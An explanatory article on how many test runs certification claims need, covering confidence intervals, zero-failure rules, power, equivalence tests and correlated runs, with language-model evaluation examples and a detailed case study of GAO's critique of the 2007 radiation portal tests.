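# How many test runs a certification needs: statistical power in tests of monitoring systems and AI models

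## What a number of test runs can and cannot show

Certification testing means trying out a device or computer system a limited number of times to support a claim about how it will behave in use. The claim may be that a detector picks out a radioactive source in nine trucks out of ten, that a new product beats the old one, or that an AI model almost never gives a dangerous answer. Each claim is an inference from the runs testers made to the far larger number they did not, and the number of runs needed depends on the claim. The statistical rules for such inferences are mostly old (several date from the 1920s and 1930s) and not very hard, but a tester with a tight schedule can easily break them. In *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008), the US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, objected to a government report that compared radiation detectors using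 1 to 10 runs per test.

### Runs, rates and intervals

A run is one execution of a test under one test condition, meaning one combination of source, shielding and speed for a detector, or of task and settings for an AI model. The tester scores each run as a success or a failure, or sometimes with a number. The tester wants to know the true rate, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the test could be repeated endlessly.

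Each run is then like drawing a ball from an urn that holds an unknown share of white balls. If the true rate is p, and no run influences another, the probability of exactly k successes in n runs is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the n runs succeed. Suppose a detector succeeds in 18 runs out of 20. The obvious summary is 90 percent. But a detector with a true rate of 80 percent would do at least that well in about one batch of 20 in five, and a detector with a true rate of 95 percent would do that badly or worse in about one batch in four. The result fits both of them comfortably.

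A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed from the runs by a method that captures the true rate in 95 percent of repetitions. The most literal method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the formula above and gives what statisticians call the exact interval. For 18 successes in 20 runs, the interval's lower end is the true rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, about 68 percent. Its upper end is the true rate at which 18 or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, about 99 percent. Often only the lower end matters, because the buyer wants to know whether the detector is good enough. The tester can then put the whole 5 percent at that end, which gives a lower bound of about 72 percent.

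Other accepted methods give slightly different answers. For the same 18 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent and the Jeffreys interval from about 72 to 98. They differ because 20 runs have only 21 possible results, and therefore only 21 possible intervals, while the true rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. As the true rate changes, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains it (the coverage) jumps up and down. This happens with any method, and *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) attributes it to the limited number of possible results. No method can have exactly 95 percent coverage at every true rate, so the designer of a method has to choose whether to err above or below 95 percent.

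The exact Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95 percent coverage for every true rate, but it is wider than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, whose coverage averages about 95 percent and falls below that for some true rates. Wilson's formula, from 1927, uses the bell-shaped normal curve as an approximation and has roughly the effect of adding two successes and two failures to the count. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a distribution that expresses very little prior knowledge of the true rate, updates it with the observed runs and keeps the middle 95 percent. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends either of these two for 40 runs or fewer and calls the exact interval "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not need its guarantee. A certifier may well need it, since a certificate is supposed to provide a guarantee.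 With several hundred runs, the choice hardly matters unless the true rate is very close to 0 or 100 percent.

Introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval, but it is unreliable. Its 95 percent version takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 times √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of runs. For 18 successes in 20 runs, it stretches from 77 to 103 percent, although a rate cannot exceed 100 percent. For 20 successes in 20 runs, it has no width and wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be 100 percent. Brown and colleagues showed that its coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, is erratic even in large tests. For a true rate of 0.5 percent, coverage is 94.5 percent with 591 runs and 79.2 percent with 592. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) also advises against the Wald interval for general use.

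### When every run succeeds

A clean result is a test in which the failure or harm that the tester looked for never occurred. Its arithmetic is simpler than that of mixed results. If the true rate of success is R, the probability that n runs all succeed is R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least R, the tester needs enough runs that a system with a true rate of R or lower would have produced an unbroken string of successes no more than 5 percent of the time. Setting R^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

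n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For R = 0.95, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the tester needs 59 successes in a row. Claiming at least 90 percent requires 29, and claiming at least 99 percent requires 299.

The confidence level matters as much as the rate. To show a true rate of at least 95 percent, a tester needs 90 straight successes at 99 percent confidence, 59 at 95 percent, 45 at 90 percent and 20 at 63.2 percent. The standards organisation ASTM lists all four levels as common choices in its guide to tests of this kind. A manufacturer who reports "95 percent reliability demonstrated" without the confidence level could have made 20 runs or 90. Engineers also derive the formula from Bayes' theorem, which Electronics Cooling's *statistics corner a failure to fail* (2025) uses to relate reliability, confidence and the number of samples in a test without failures. A Bayesian who starts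 by treating all true rates as equally likely needs 58 successes instead of 59 at 95 percent confidence.

Solving the same equation for the failure rate gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest rate that n runs without a failure cannot rule out at 95% confidence. This is close to 3/n when n is larger than about 30, because −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible (95 percent confidence) | 3/n |
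|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor the safety of medicines, traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature and notes that regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that no trial patient suffered. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons who had reported series of operations with no deaths, and credits the statistician Hanley with working out its implications in 1983. The numerator is 3 only at 95 percent confidence. It is 2.3 at 90 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends varying the confidence level in this way for small early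 trials of new treatments.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. Passing 59 straight runs would establish a true rate of at least 95 percent, but even a detector with a true rate of 99 percent does this only 55 percent of the time. A detector with a true rate of 97 percent, still better than required, passes 17 percent of the time. The remedy is to make more runs and allow a few failures. One failure in 93 runs supports the same claim as none in 59, and so do two failures in 124. The 99 percent detector passes the 93-run plan 76 percent of the time and the 124-run plan 87 percent of the time. All three plans give the buyer the same protection, but the longer ones are fairer to the manufacturer because they reject good systems less often.

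### Comparing two systems

Showing that one system beats another takes far more runs than most people would guess, because both systems' rates are uncertain. The false alarm rate is the probability of declaring a difference when the two true rates are equal, and testers conventionally hold it to 5 percent. They call a result statistically significant if equal systems would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time. A tester can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a test of a given size detects a true difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80 percent. The smallest true difference that a test detects with that power is its minimum detectable difference.

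The 5 percent chance of a false alarm applies to a single comparison. A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons between equal systems has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects for every possible pairwise comparison in the data, including any the user might leave out of the write-up.

For two systems with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs that each system needs is

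n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constant 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The first square root measures the noise that would be present if the systems were equal, which determines how large a gap has to be before it counts as significant. The second measures the noise when the difference is real. Take 70 percent against 90 percent. The average is 80 percent, the bracket comes to 1.109 + 0.461 = 1.570, its square is 2.46, and dividing by 0.2² = 0.04 gives 61.6. Each system needs 62 runs. For 80 against 90 percent the answer is 199 runs per system, or about 400 in all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a somewhat simpler formula for tests of language models, with one noise term instead of two, and for separate sets of runs it yields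 59 and 197.

Small differences take many runs to detect because the difference is squared in the denominator. Halving the difference raises the number of runs needed about fourfold. This is because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs.

| True rates | Difference | Runs per system |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 20 points | 62 |
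| 75% and 85% | 10 points | 250 |
| 77.5% and 82.5% | 5 points | 1,004 |
| 80% and 90% | 10 points | 199 |
| 70% and 80% | 10 points | 294 |

The first three rows keep the average at 80 percent and show the quadrupling clearly. The last two show why it is only approximate. Rates near 100 percent vary less from batch to batch than rates near 50 percent, so detecting the same ten-point difference takes fewer runs near the top of the scale.

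Often the budget sets the number of runs, and the remaining question is how large a difference between two systems the test can detect. Suppose the better system has a true rate of 90 percent. With 100 runs per system, the test has 80 percent power only if the other system's true rate is 75 percent or lower. With 20 runs per system, the other system's rate would have to be about 51 percent or lower.

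With so few runs, the normal curve behind the formula is a poor approximation, so statisticians use Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need it. Suppose one detector succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and another in 14 of 20, for a total of 8 failures in 40 runs. If the detectors were equally good, those 8 failures would be spread at random among the 40 runs. The test calculates how often random spreading would give a split at least as uneven as 2 against 6. Here the answer is 24 percent of the time (the p-value), so a gap of 20 percentage points between two detectors with 20 runs each could easily be due to chance.

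If each system gets only three runs, no possible outcome is significant, because even three successes against none has a p-value of 10 percent. With five runs each, five successes against one is just significant, with a p-value of 4.8 percent, but five against two falls well short. Fisher's test is conservative in the same way as the exact interval, and for the same reason. A common correction for this raises the number of runs in the earlier example from 62 to about 72.

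Weak tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. In the example of two detectors with true rates of 90 and 70 percent and 20 runs each, the true gap is 20 points. Under Fisher's test, the smallest gap that reaches significance is 25 points (20 successes against 15), and most pairs of scores need 30 or 35. Only lucky batches reach significance, so every significant result overstates the difference, even if the testers are honest. The test detects the difference 24 percent of the time, and the average observed gap in those cases is about 35 points, nearly twice the real one. Anyone who buys the better detector on that evidence should expect a smaller gap in a retest. With several hundred runs per system, almost every batch would reach significance, and the exaggeration would nearly disappear.

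### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The same test misses the 20-point gap the other 76 percent of the time, and the tester then reports that the detectors are statistically indistinguishable. That phrase means that the data do not show a difference, but readers tend to think it means that the systems perform alike, and testers sometimes encourage this reading. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* argues against it by pointing out that cutting the number of participants in a trial makes an insignificant result more likely without making the two groups more equal. If an insignificant result were evidence of equality, testers could most easily prove that two products are the same by running very few tests.

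An insignificant result can be informative if the test had enough power. If the tester had made 500 runs per system, a real gap of 20 points would almost certainly have shown up, so its absence would be strong evidence against a gap that large. *Statistical significance and its critics* likewise points out that a test may have had little capability of reaching significance even if a meaningful effect existed. When somebody reports that no difference appeared, the first thing to ask for is therefore the test's power.

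An equivalence test directly tests a claim of sameness. No finite test can show that a difference is exactly zero, so before looking at any data the tester fixes a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the tester may claim equivalence only if the runs provide enough evidence to reject that assumption in both directions. In practice, the tester computes a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5 percent each. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests to biologists for this purpose, along with confidence intervals compared against a threshold for what matters.

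Similar results in a small test don't establish that two detectors are equivalent. If one detector succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and another in 17 of 20, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly −12 to +22 points. The test therefore fails to show equivalence within a margin of 10 points, since the second detector could be 20 points worse. If both detectors had a true success rate of 90 percent, the tester would need about 155 runs per detector for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence within 10 points, and about 617 for a margin of 5 points. Showing that two systems are equivalent takes about as many runs as showing that they differ.

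When only one direction matters, as when a cheaper monitor must not perform worse than the one it replaces, a noninferiority test checks whether any loss in performance is smaller than a chosen margin. Choosing the margin requires a judgement about consequences, which statistics cannot provide. A 5-point drop in detection may be trivial for a smoke alarm in a shed but unacceptable at a port. The margin must be set before the test.

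### Paired and correlated runs

The sample sizes so far assume that the two systems are tested on separate sets of runs and that all runs are independent. Testers can benefit from dropping the first assumption. If both systems face the same 100 conditions, some will be easy for both and some hard for both, and comparing results condition by condition removes that shared variation. Suppose system A succeeds in 90 conditions and system B in 80. An unpaired Fisher test gives a p-value of about 7 percent, which is not significant. Suppose also that both succeeded in 79 conditions, both failed in 9, A alone succeeded in 11 and B alone in 1. Only the 12 disagreements help show which system is better. If the systems were equal, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor A or B, and a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1, in either direction, would occur 0.6 percent of the time. The paired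 comparison therefore gives strong evidence that A is better, although the unpaired test was inconclusive. To use this method, testers must keep the results for each condition, not just the totals.

Miller recommends pairing for nearly all comparisons of language models, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In his worked example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Detecting a gap of 3 points then takes 969 questions, whereas the same formula gives about 1,450 without pairing.

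Correlation between runs of a single system works against the tester. Ten runs with one detector on one afternoon share that detector's quirks and that afternoon's weather, and ten answers from one person share that person's knowledge. Suppose the tester makes m runs on each unit (a unit may be a device, a person or a passage of text), and any two runs on the same unit have correlation r. The variance of the average is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent runs. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent runs that would carry as much information as the N runs actually made, is therefore

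N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective sample size is N when r = 0 and falls to the number of units when r = 1, because every repeat on a unit is then a copy of the first. With r = 0.5, 100 runs on ten detectors, ten runs each, are worth only about 18 independent runs.

Real test sets show losses of about this size. MGSM, a test of school mathematics for language models, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error (the usual measure of the noise in an average) was 1.88 times the naive estimate. Dividing the number of questions by the square of that ratio gives the effective sample size, so the 2,500 questions provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages,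 the ratio was 3.05, and the effective sample size is a little over 1,000. A tester who ignores the grouping gets intervals that are too narrow and far more false alarms than the intended 5 percent.

The same applies when a tester runs an AI model several times on one question. Repeats help because a model may answer differently each time, but they cannot replace new questions. In Miller's example, which compares two models on 198 questions, the minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model and 7.5 points with ten. By his formula, unlimited repeats would still leave it at about 6.6 points, because the remaining noise comes from the choice of those 198 questions.

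## The 2007 radiation portal tests: comparisons drawn from one to ten runs

In early 2007 a US government office tested a new kind of radiation monitor at the Nevada Test Site, and a purchase worth up to $1.2 billion depended on the results. Some of its tests had 60 runs and some had only one. The office had planned to exclude the smallest tests from the purchasing decision but then decided to include them. Auditors at GAO objected that those tests could not support many of the comparisons the office had drawn from them.

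### What the Secretary had to certify

At US ports and border crossings, trucks pass through portals, which are pairs of panels that measure radiation. The panels in use in 2007 contained a plastic, polyvinyl toluene, that detects radiation but cannot identify the material emitting it, so ceramic tile can set off the alarm just as highly enriched uranium can. After an alarm, Customs officers sent the truck through a second plastic portal and scanned the container with a handheld identifier. This device can tell radioactive materials apart, but its detector is small and it often gives no clear answer. The officers could then send the reading to Customs scientists or search the container.

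The Department of Homeland Security's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which develops such equipment, wanted one machine that could detect a radiation source and identify it in a single pass. An advanced spectroscopic portal does both by measuring the radiation's energy spectrum, which differs from one material to another. In July 2006 the office awarded contracts to Raytheon, Canberra and Thermo. Congress then barred full-scale purchase until the Secretary of Homeland Security had certified "that a significant increase in operational effectiveness will be achieved".

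That clause doesn't specify how large the increase must be or how to measure effectiveness, so nobody could work out from the law how many runs the tests needed. For the new portals, effectiveness meant both raising fewer alarms over harmless cargo and catching dangerous material at least as reliably as the old equipment.

The nuisance alarm rate is fairly easy to test, because every passing truck is a run. *Nuclear Smuggling Detection* (Oxford, 2008), a statement to Congress by the detection office's director, gives rates of 1.70 percent for plastic portals at a New York container terminal and 0.11 and 0.12 percent for two of the new portals. Fewer than 600 trucks through each type of portal would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that large. Testing threat detection is much harder, because somebody has to load real nuclear material into a container and drive it through the portal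 for every run.

### Phase 1 and Phase 3

The detection office tested the portals in Nevada in two rounds. Phase 1, in February and March 2007, had 15 to 60 runs per test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, worked out how many times a truck had to carry each load through the portals to give statistically useful results. The office intended Phase 1 to support the Secretary's decision, and told GAO more than once, including in writing, that only Phase 1 data would go into the report requesting certification. Phase 2 consisted only of writing the Phase 1 report.

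Phase 3 followed in the spring, with 1 to 10 runs per test. It was mainly meant to help programmers improve the software that identifies sources, which had known weaknesses, so the office wanted data on as many sources, kinds of shielding and cargo arrangements as possible. The office also tried different truck speeds to help plan how officers should carry out second inspections. Time was limited, so more variety meant fewer repetitions. The test plan acknowledged this limitation and ruled out using Phase 3 to support a decision on full-scale production.

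The office reversed that position at a congressional hearing on 18 September 2007, where GAO testified that Phase 1 was biased. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Nuclear Terrorism Prevention* (2008), Huban Gowadia, an assistant director of the detection office, replied that Phase 1 was only part of the evidence and that the Secretary would also have "much more data". The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, complained that the office now meant to rely on two sets of tests that it had not designed for certification and that "may lack sufficient statistical power". Nobody outside the office could check this at the time, because the Phase 3 report did not exist yet. Oxford told the subcommittee that he had not seen a final version.

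In the finished report, the office wrote that Phase 3 provided "relevant insights" and that the Secretary should consider the results. GAO pointed out that the office did not specify the insights. The office also did not explain why it had abandoned the position in the test plan.

### Percentages without their ranges

GAO's plainest example is a portal that identifies a source in all five runs of a test. Citing the Phase 3 report, GAO wrote that this result means only that the portal's true identification rate is no lower than about 60 percent. The text gives the confidence level as "9 percent", evidently a misprint for 90 or 95, since the bound at 9 percent confidence would be 98 percent.

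GAO did not publish the calculation. The recalculated bounds, p-values and sample sizes from here on come from applying standard formulas to the percentages GAO quoted. For five successes in five runs, the exact lower bound is the fifth root of 0.05, or 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and 63 percent at 90 percent confidence. A bound of 60 percent corresponds to 92 percent confidence. The 95 percent Wilson interval starts at 57 percent and the Jeffreys interval at 62 percent. "About 60" is therefore a fair summary, although the figure depends on the method. A portal that misses four sources in ten would get a perfect score in about one in 13 five-run tests.

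Results in the middle of the scale were also uncertain. In one series of tests, the office reported that the three new portals had correctly identified an unshielded type of source between 34 and 50 percent of the time. GAO noted that the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent for the 50 percent result, and from about 10 to 65 percent for the 34 percent result. The office had shown these ranges on its own graphs but left them out of the text, where it discussed the percentages as though they were certain.

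GAO did not give the number of runs behind either percentage, but the published ranges are about as wide as one would expect from roughly 4 to 12 runs. By the exact method, 4 successes in 8 runs give an interval from 16 to 84 percent, and 4 in 12 give one from 10 to 65 percent. By Wilson's method, 2 successes in 4 runs give 15 to 85 percent, and 3 in 9 give 12 to 65 percent.

No single test of ten runs or fewer can produce the figure of 34 percent. The closest possible results are 33 percent (three successes in nine runs) and 37.5 percent (three in eight). According to a GAO footnote, the office analyzed this series by category (medical sources, industrial sources and special nuclear material, the kind that can fuel a weapon) instead of by individual source, so the percentage probably combines several small tests.

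Pooling runs like this gives more runs per percentage, but the percentage then describes a particular mix of sources, and a different mix might well have given a different result. If the category is meant to represent any medical source that might turn up in a truck, the runs are also correlated, because a portal that fails to recognize one isotope will tend to fail on it every time. With four runs on each of three sources and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same source, the 12 runs have an effective sample size of about 5.

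### "Statistically indistinguishable"

The detection office repeatedly described the three companies' portals as statistically indistinguishable. In one passage that GAO quoted, the office said this of their performance on a category of shielded source, where the probability of a correct alarm varied from about 0.84 to 0.92. GAO objected that readers would conclude that the portals performed alike, when the office had made too few runs to know whether they did.

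If two portals had true detection rates of 84 and 92 percent, the tester would need about 258 runs per portal for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With ten runs per portal, the most that a Phase 3 test had, Fisher's exact test would detect it less than 1 percent of the time. The difference matters because the weaker portal would miss 16 sources in 100, twice as many as the better one. The gap between 34 and 50 percent in the earlier example is wider, but detecting it would still take about 149 runs per portal.

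No result can be significant in tests with three or fewer runs per portal, so the office could have called the portals statistically indistinguishable before running those tests. The basis for that description is also unclear, because GAO noted in a footnote that the Phase 3 report contained no significance tests of the differences.

Early in the report, the office explained that results were often indistinguishable "because the small sample sizes induce large uncertainties", and gave five or fewer runs as an example. But in the executive summary it reported that, for the configurations tested, the new portals had "equal performance down to the lowest source activity tested". The tests were far too small to show that the portals were equivalent. Even if two portals both had true rates of 90 percent, ten runs on each would have an 80 percent chance of ruling out only differences larger than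 about 39 percentage points. A buyer who believed the summary might reasonably have chosen among the three companies on price alone.

### The new portals against the old equipment

The office also concluded that the handheld identifiers performed poorly compared with the new portals. In GAO's example, one company's portal correctly identified a type of source about 50 percent of the time and the handhelds about 10 percent. If each had ten runs, those rates mean 5 successes against 1, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 14 percent. A test of that size would detect a true gap of 40 points only about 30 percent of the time. The office would have needed 20 to 25 runs with each device to reach 80 percent power, which is within the range of runs used in Phase 1.

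Based on the ranges on the office's graphs, the auditors wrote that the difference between portals and handhelds might not be statistically significant for three of the five types of source material. They added, correctly, that this did not make the two equally good. But requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test of significance. For example, the exact 95 percent intervals for 7 successes in 10 runs and 1 success in 10 are 35 to 93 percent and 0.3 to 45 percent. They overlap by about ten points, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 2 percent. Testing the differences directly might have confirmed some that the auditors doubted.

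Agreement between tests also strengthens the evidence. If a second test also gave 5 out of 10 against 1 out of 10, the combined result would be 10 out of 20 against 2 out of 20, with a p-value of about 1.4 percent. Oxford testified that the new portals outperformed the handhelds in every category of source except unshielded industrial ones, whose signals are so strong that both did about equally well. A lead that recurs across categories is unlikely to be pure luck, even when each test is too small to establish it. The handhelds probably did identify fewer sources in Nevada. It is less clear how much worse they would do at a port, because the office left out part of the procedure that Customs officers follow with them.

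The comparison with the plastic (PVT) portals had a different weakness. In its executive summary, the office credited the new portals with "detection limits equal to or better than those of any of the PVT systems". According to GAO, the underlying test used a single source material. Moving that source within the container changed how the two kinds of portal compared, and the plastic portals seemed to detect some other materials better. More runs with the same source in the same place would not have revealed these differences.

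Oxford's testimony explains part of it. The office measured the detection limits with a stand-in for plutonium to check whether the new portals were at least as sensitive as the plastic ones, as Customs required. The plastic portals alarmed more often at medical and industrial sources, he said, because the new portals' software classed the smaller sources as harmless. At the request of Customs, the office later changed the software to send industrial sources for a second inspection. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a low alarm rate reflects the detector's sensitivity or a decision by the programmers.

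The summary's account of shielding, the material around a source that absorbs some of its radiation, was similarly favorable. The office wrote that the new portals could identify sources inside "almost all but the thickest shielding configuration tested", but GAO found that the test plan described all of the shielding in Phase 3 as light. Oxford emphasized that some of it exceeded the government's requirements because the office wanted to find out where performance began to fall off. Both statements can be true if the government required very little shielding. The summary also left out how many of the sources the portals had identified, and how often.

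### What Phase 1's runs could support

Phase 1 used 15 to 60 runs per test, which made it a much stronger basis for a decision than Phase 3, but 60 runs can detect much smaller differences than 15. The table compares both run counts with Phase 3. Its last column assumes that one system has a true rate of 90 percent and gives the highest true rate for a second system at which Fisher's test would detect the difference 80 percent of the time.

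| Runs per test | Lower bound if every run succeeds (95 percent confidence) | 95 percent interval if 80 percent of runs succeed | Rate that the test can distinguish from 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 28% to 99% | about 7% |
| 10 | 74% | 44% to 97% | about 23% |
| 15 | 82% | 52% to 96% | about 36% |
| 60 | 95% | 68% to 89% | about 68% |

A comparison with 60 runs can distinguish an excellent portal from a mediocre one. With only 15 runs, it can reliably distinguish an excellent portal only from a bad one. Even with 60 runs, Phase 1 could not have shown whether two portals were equally good, because it would have detected a difference between success rates of 84 and 92 percent only about one time in five.

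More runs did not settle the main question either. In July 2007, Secretary Michael Chertoff announced an independent review, and a team of outside experts studied the results. According to Oxford's summary, the team considered what would happen with the 13 objects used in Phase 1 if the new portals replaced the handhelds in second inspections. It found no effect on the chance of missing a threat, provided that Customs scientists resolved every "unknown" result from a handheld. If officers had to resolve many of those results in the field, the new portals could substantially reduce the chance of missing a threat for nine of the 13 objects, and by at least 20 to 30 percent for most of those nine. The team could not draw a conclusion about the other four.

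The comparison therefore depended on what happened after an "unknown". Oxford said that handhelds returned "unknown" in up to 60 percent of cases. He argued that the first assumption was unrealistic because Customs scientists received about 3,000 readings a year and would have had to handle at least 40,000. If he was right about the workload, the case for the new portals was considerably stronger, but the evidence for this came from Customs records and could not have come from any number of test runs in Nevada.

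### The department's defense

The Department of Homeland Security wrote to the auditors on 29 August 2008 that it strongly disagreed with their draft. In the letter, which GAO printed as an appendix, the department first denied hiding the limitations. The detection office had explained on page 2 of the Phase 3 report that it chose to do fewer runs on a wider range of objects instead of enough repetitions for high statistical significance. The department argued that this statement applied to the whole document and that repeating it throughout would have been "unnecessary and tedious".

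GAO answered that it had not expected the office to repeat the warning everywhere. It wanted the results themselves to reflect the limitation, so that a reader told that a portal had succeeded 34 percent of the time would also see that the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 65 percent. This standard seems more useful, because a reader who remembers a general warning from page 2 still cannot tell whether the 34 percent on page 14 is uncertain by 5 points or by 30. The graphs already showed the ranges, so adding them to the text would have taken a few words each time.

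The department also maintained that the Phase 3 report was never presented as a precise indicator of performance. That position is hard to reconcile with the sentence about "equal performance" in the report's executive summary.

The department had a good case for choosing variety over repetition, given the tests' original purpose. A programmer who wants to improve identification software learns more from ten different loads than from the same load ten times. Small tests are also better at exposing weaknesses than at proving strengths when the required standard is high. A portal with a true success rate of 90 percent will fail two runs out of two only one time in a hundred, so two failures are a strong hint that something is wrong. Two successes are weak evidence that a portal works well, because one with a true success rate of 50 percent would pass both runs one time in four. Oxford told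 Congress that the companies had already used the Phase 3 data to improve their software, and the auditors never objected to that use.

The department's best argument was that ignoring existing data in the certification would expose it to accusations of "cherry-picking". It wrote that no data should be ignored, although some might carry more weight than others. GAO agreed that the Secretary should consider all the results but replied that they should not all count equally, so the two sides nearly agreed in principle. Reporting every result with its interval would have largely met both demands, since the interval for a result from five runs is so wide that readers would give the result little weight. GAO's first recommendation, that the Secretary use Phase 3 only to find areas for improvement, goes further than the statistics require. As a fallback, GAO recommended that if the Secretary did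 want to use Phase 3, the office should revise the report to explain the limitations and state which insights had counted in the decision.

Finally, the department complained that the auditors had overlooked "by far the most comprehensive test campaign ever conducted on radiation detection equipment". The auditors replied that the amount of testing was not the issue. Many small tests can add up to strong evidence, but only if they address the same question and somebody combines them in an analysis planned for that purpose.

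### Rehearsals and the special tests

A separate dispute about Phase 1 concerned the set-up of the tests rather than the number of runs. GAO testified in September 2007 that the office had "used biased test methods that enhanced the performance" of the new portals. If a test's set-up favors the device, more runs narrow the interval around the estimate but do not remove the bias.

Before the formal tests, the office held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals", with the stated purpose of checking the software, finding faults and giving the staff practice. But the companies also collected readings and used them to adjust their software, and the auditors found that almost all of the materials in the formal tests, and most of the combinations, were the same as those in the rehearsals. Companies cannot adjust their software to a smuggler's load in advance. Suppose that a portal identifies familiar loads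 95 percent of the time and new ones 75 percent of the time, and that half of the test loads are familiar. More runs will bring the measured rate closer to 85 percent, but the portal will still identify only 75 percent of loads at a port where every load is new.

The two sides counted the overlap between the rehearsals and the formal tests differently. At the hearing, Oxford confirmed that nine of 16 sources and masking materials (harmless radioactive goods that can hide a dangerous source) had appeared in both, but he denied that this biased the tests. Gowadia pointed out that, across all the testing, the companies had seen only 26 of 90 configurations in advance. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce transcript, Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, explained why familiarity matters. He compared a masked source to a candle behind another candle. If you know how bright each one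 is, you can subtract the front candle's light and see the one behind it. He said this is a good way to calibrate an instrument, but it does not show whether the instrument can find an unfamiliar source.

GAO also complained that the masking materials were too weak to test the portals' limits. Scientists at the Department of Energy's laboratories had warned of this in November 2006, and the detection office had replied that it could not obtain stronger materials before the certification deadline, then set for June 2007. GAO's other complaint was that the office had put the handhelds at a disadvantage. When a handheld identifies a threat during a second inspection or gives an uncertain result, officers are supposed to send the data to Customs scientists, but the formal tests skipped that step. Both the rehearsal and the skipped step favored the new portals, since rehearsal raises their score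 and skipping the step lowers the score of the equipment they were to replace.

One set of tests might have shown how much the rehearsals had helped. At the office's request, experts from Sandia National Laboratories ran special tests during the same campaign, using 12 combinations of threat, masking and shielding materials that differed from those in the rehearsals and formal tests. Neither the companies nor the people operating the portals knew what was in the containers. But GAO noted that the tests were not completely blind, because some of the nuclear materials were also used for the portals' daily calibration, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had no part in setting the number of runs. The number of runs was again small. If a portal had identified all 12 combinations in one run each, the lower bound on its true identification rate for loads of that kind would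 have been 78 percent.

Sandia did not claim more than this allowed. It stated that the tests "were never intended to demonstrate conformity" with performance requirements, and it listed improvements to the portals and to the rigor of the testing. GAO thought this account, unlike the Phase 3 report, accurately described what the tests could show. Sandia also concluded that the office's assessment "was not biased", after checking whether the reported results matched the underlying data and whether anyone had manipulated them. The auditors' complaint was about the choice of materials and procedures, which can favor one side even when the data are reported faithfully.

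Thompson (2008), who chaired the independent review, told Congress in *Nuclear Smuggling Detection* that the 2007 test procedures "were not ideal" but that his team had found no evidence that they had biased the results. He also said that the data were insufficient to judge the new portals in first inspections, where the detection office expected the greatest benefit. In a passage released by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, the team criticized the testing for not measuring the range of the portals' performance, including the smallest amounts of material that they could detect. American City & County's *Report Finds Inconclusive Answers To Radiation Detector Test* quotes the team as saying that even with all the results, it was "difficult to form conclusions about operational effectiveness". In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Says Independent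 Report on DNDO Confirms Earlier Findings*, Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman, said that the review confirmed the auditors' view that the testing was unreliable.

The evidence of bias is mixed. The auditors showed that the companies had practiced on much of the test material. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but the auditors did not show how much the practice had raised them. The review team found no bias, which is weak reassurance unless the available data could have revealed it. A fresh test with unfamiliar loads and enough runs would have been more informative than either the auditors' or the review team's argument. Chertoff had already postponed his decision in the autumn of 2007, and in 2008 the detection office returned to Nevada to test the portals again.

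## The 2008 portal retest: repeating one test or covering many conditions

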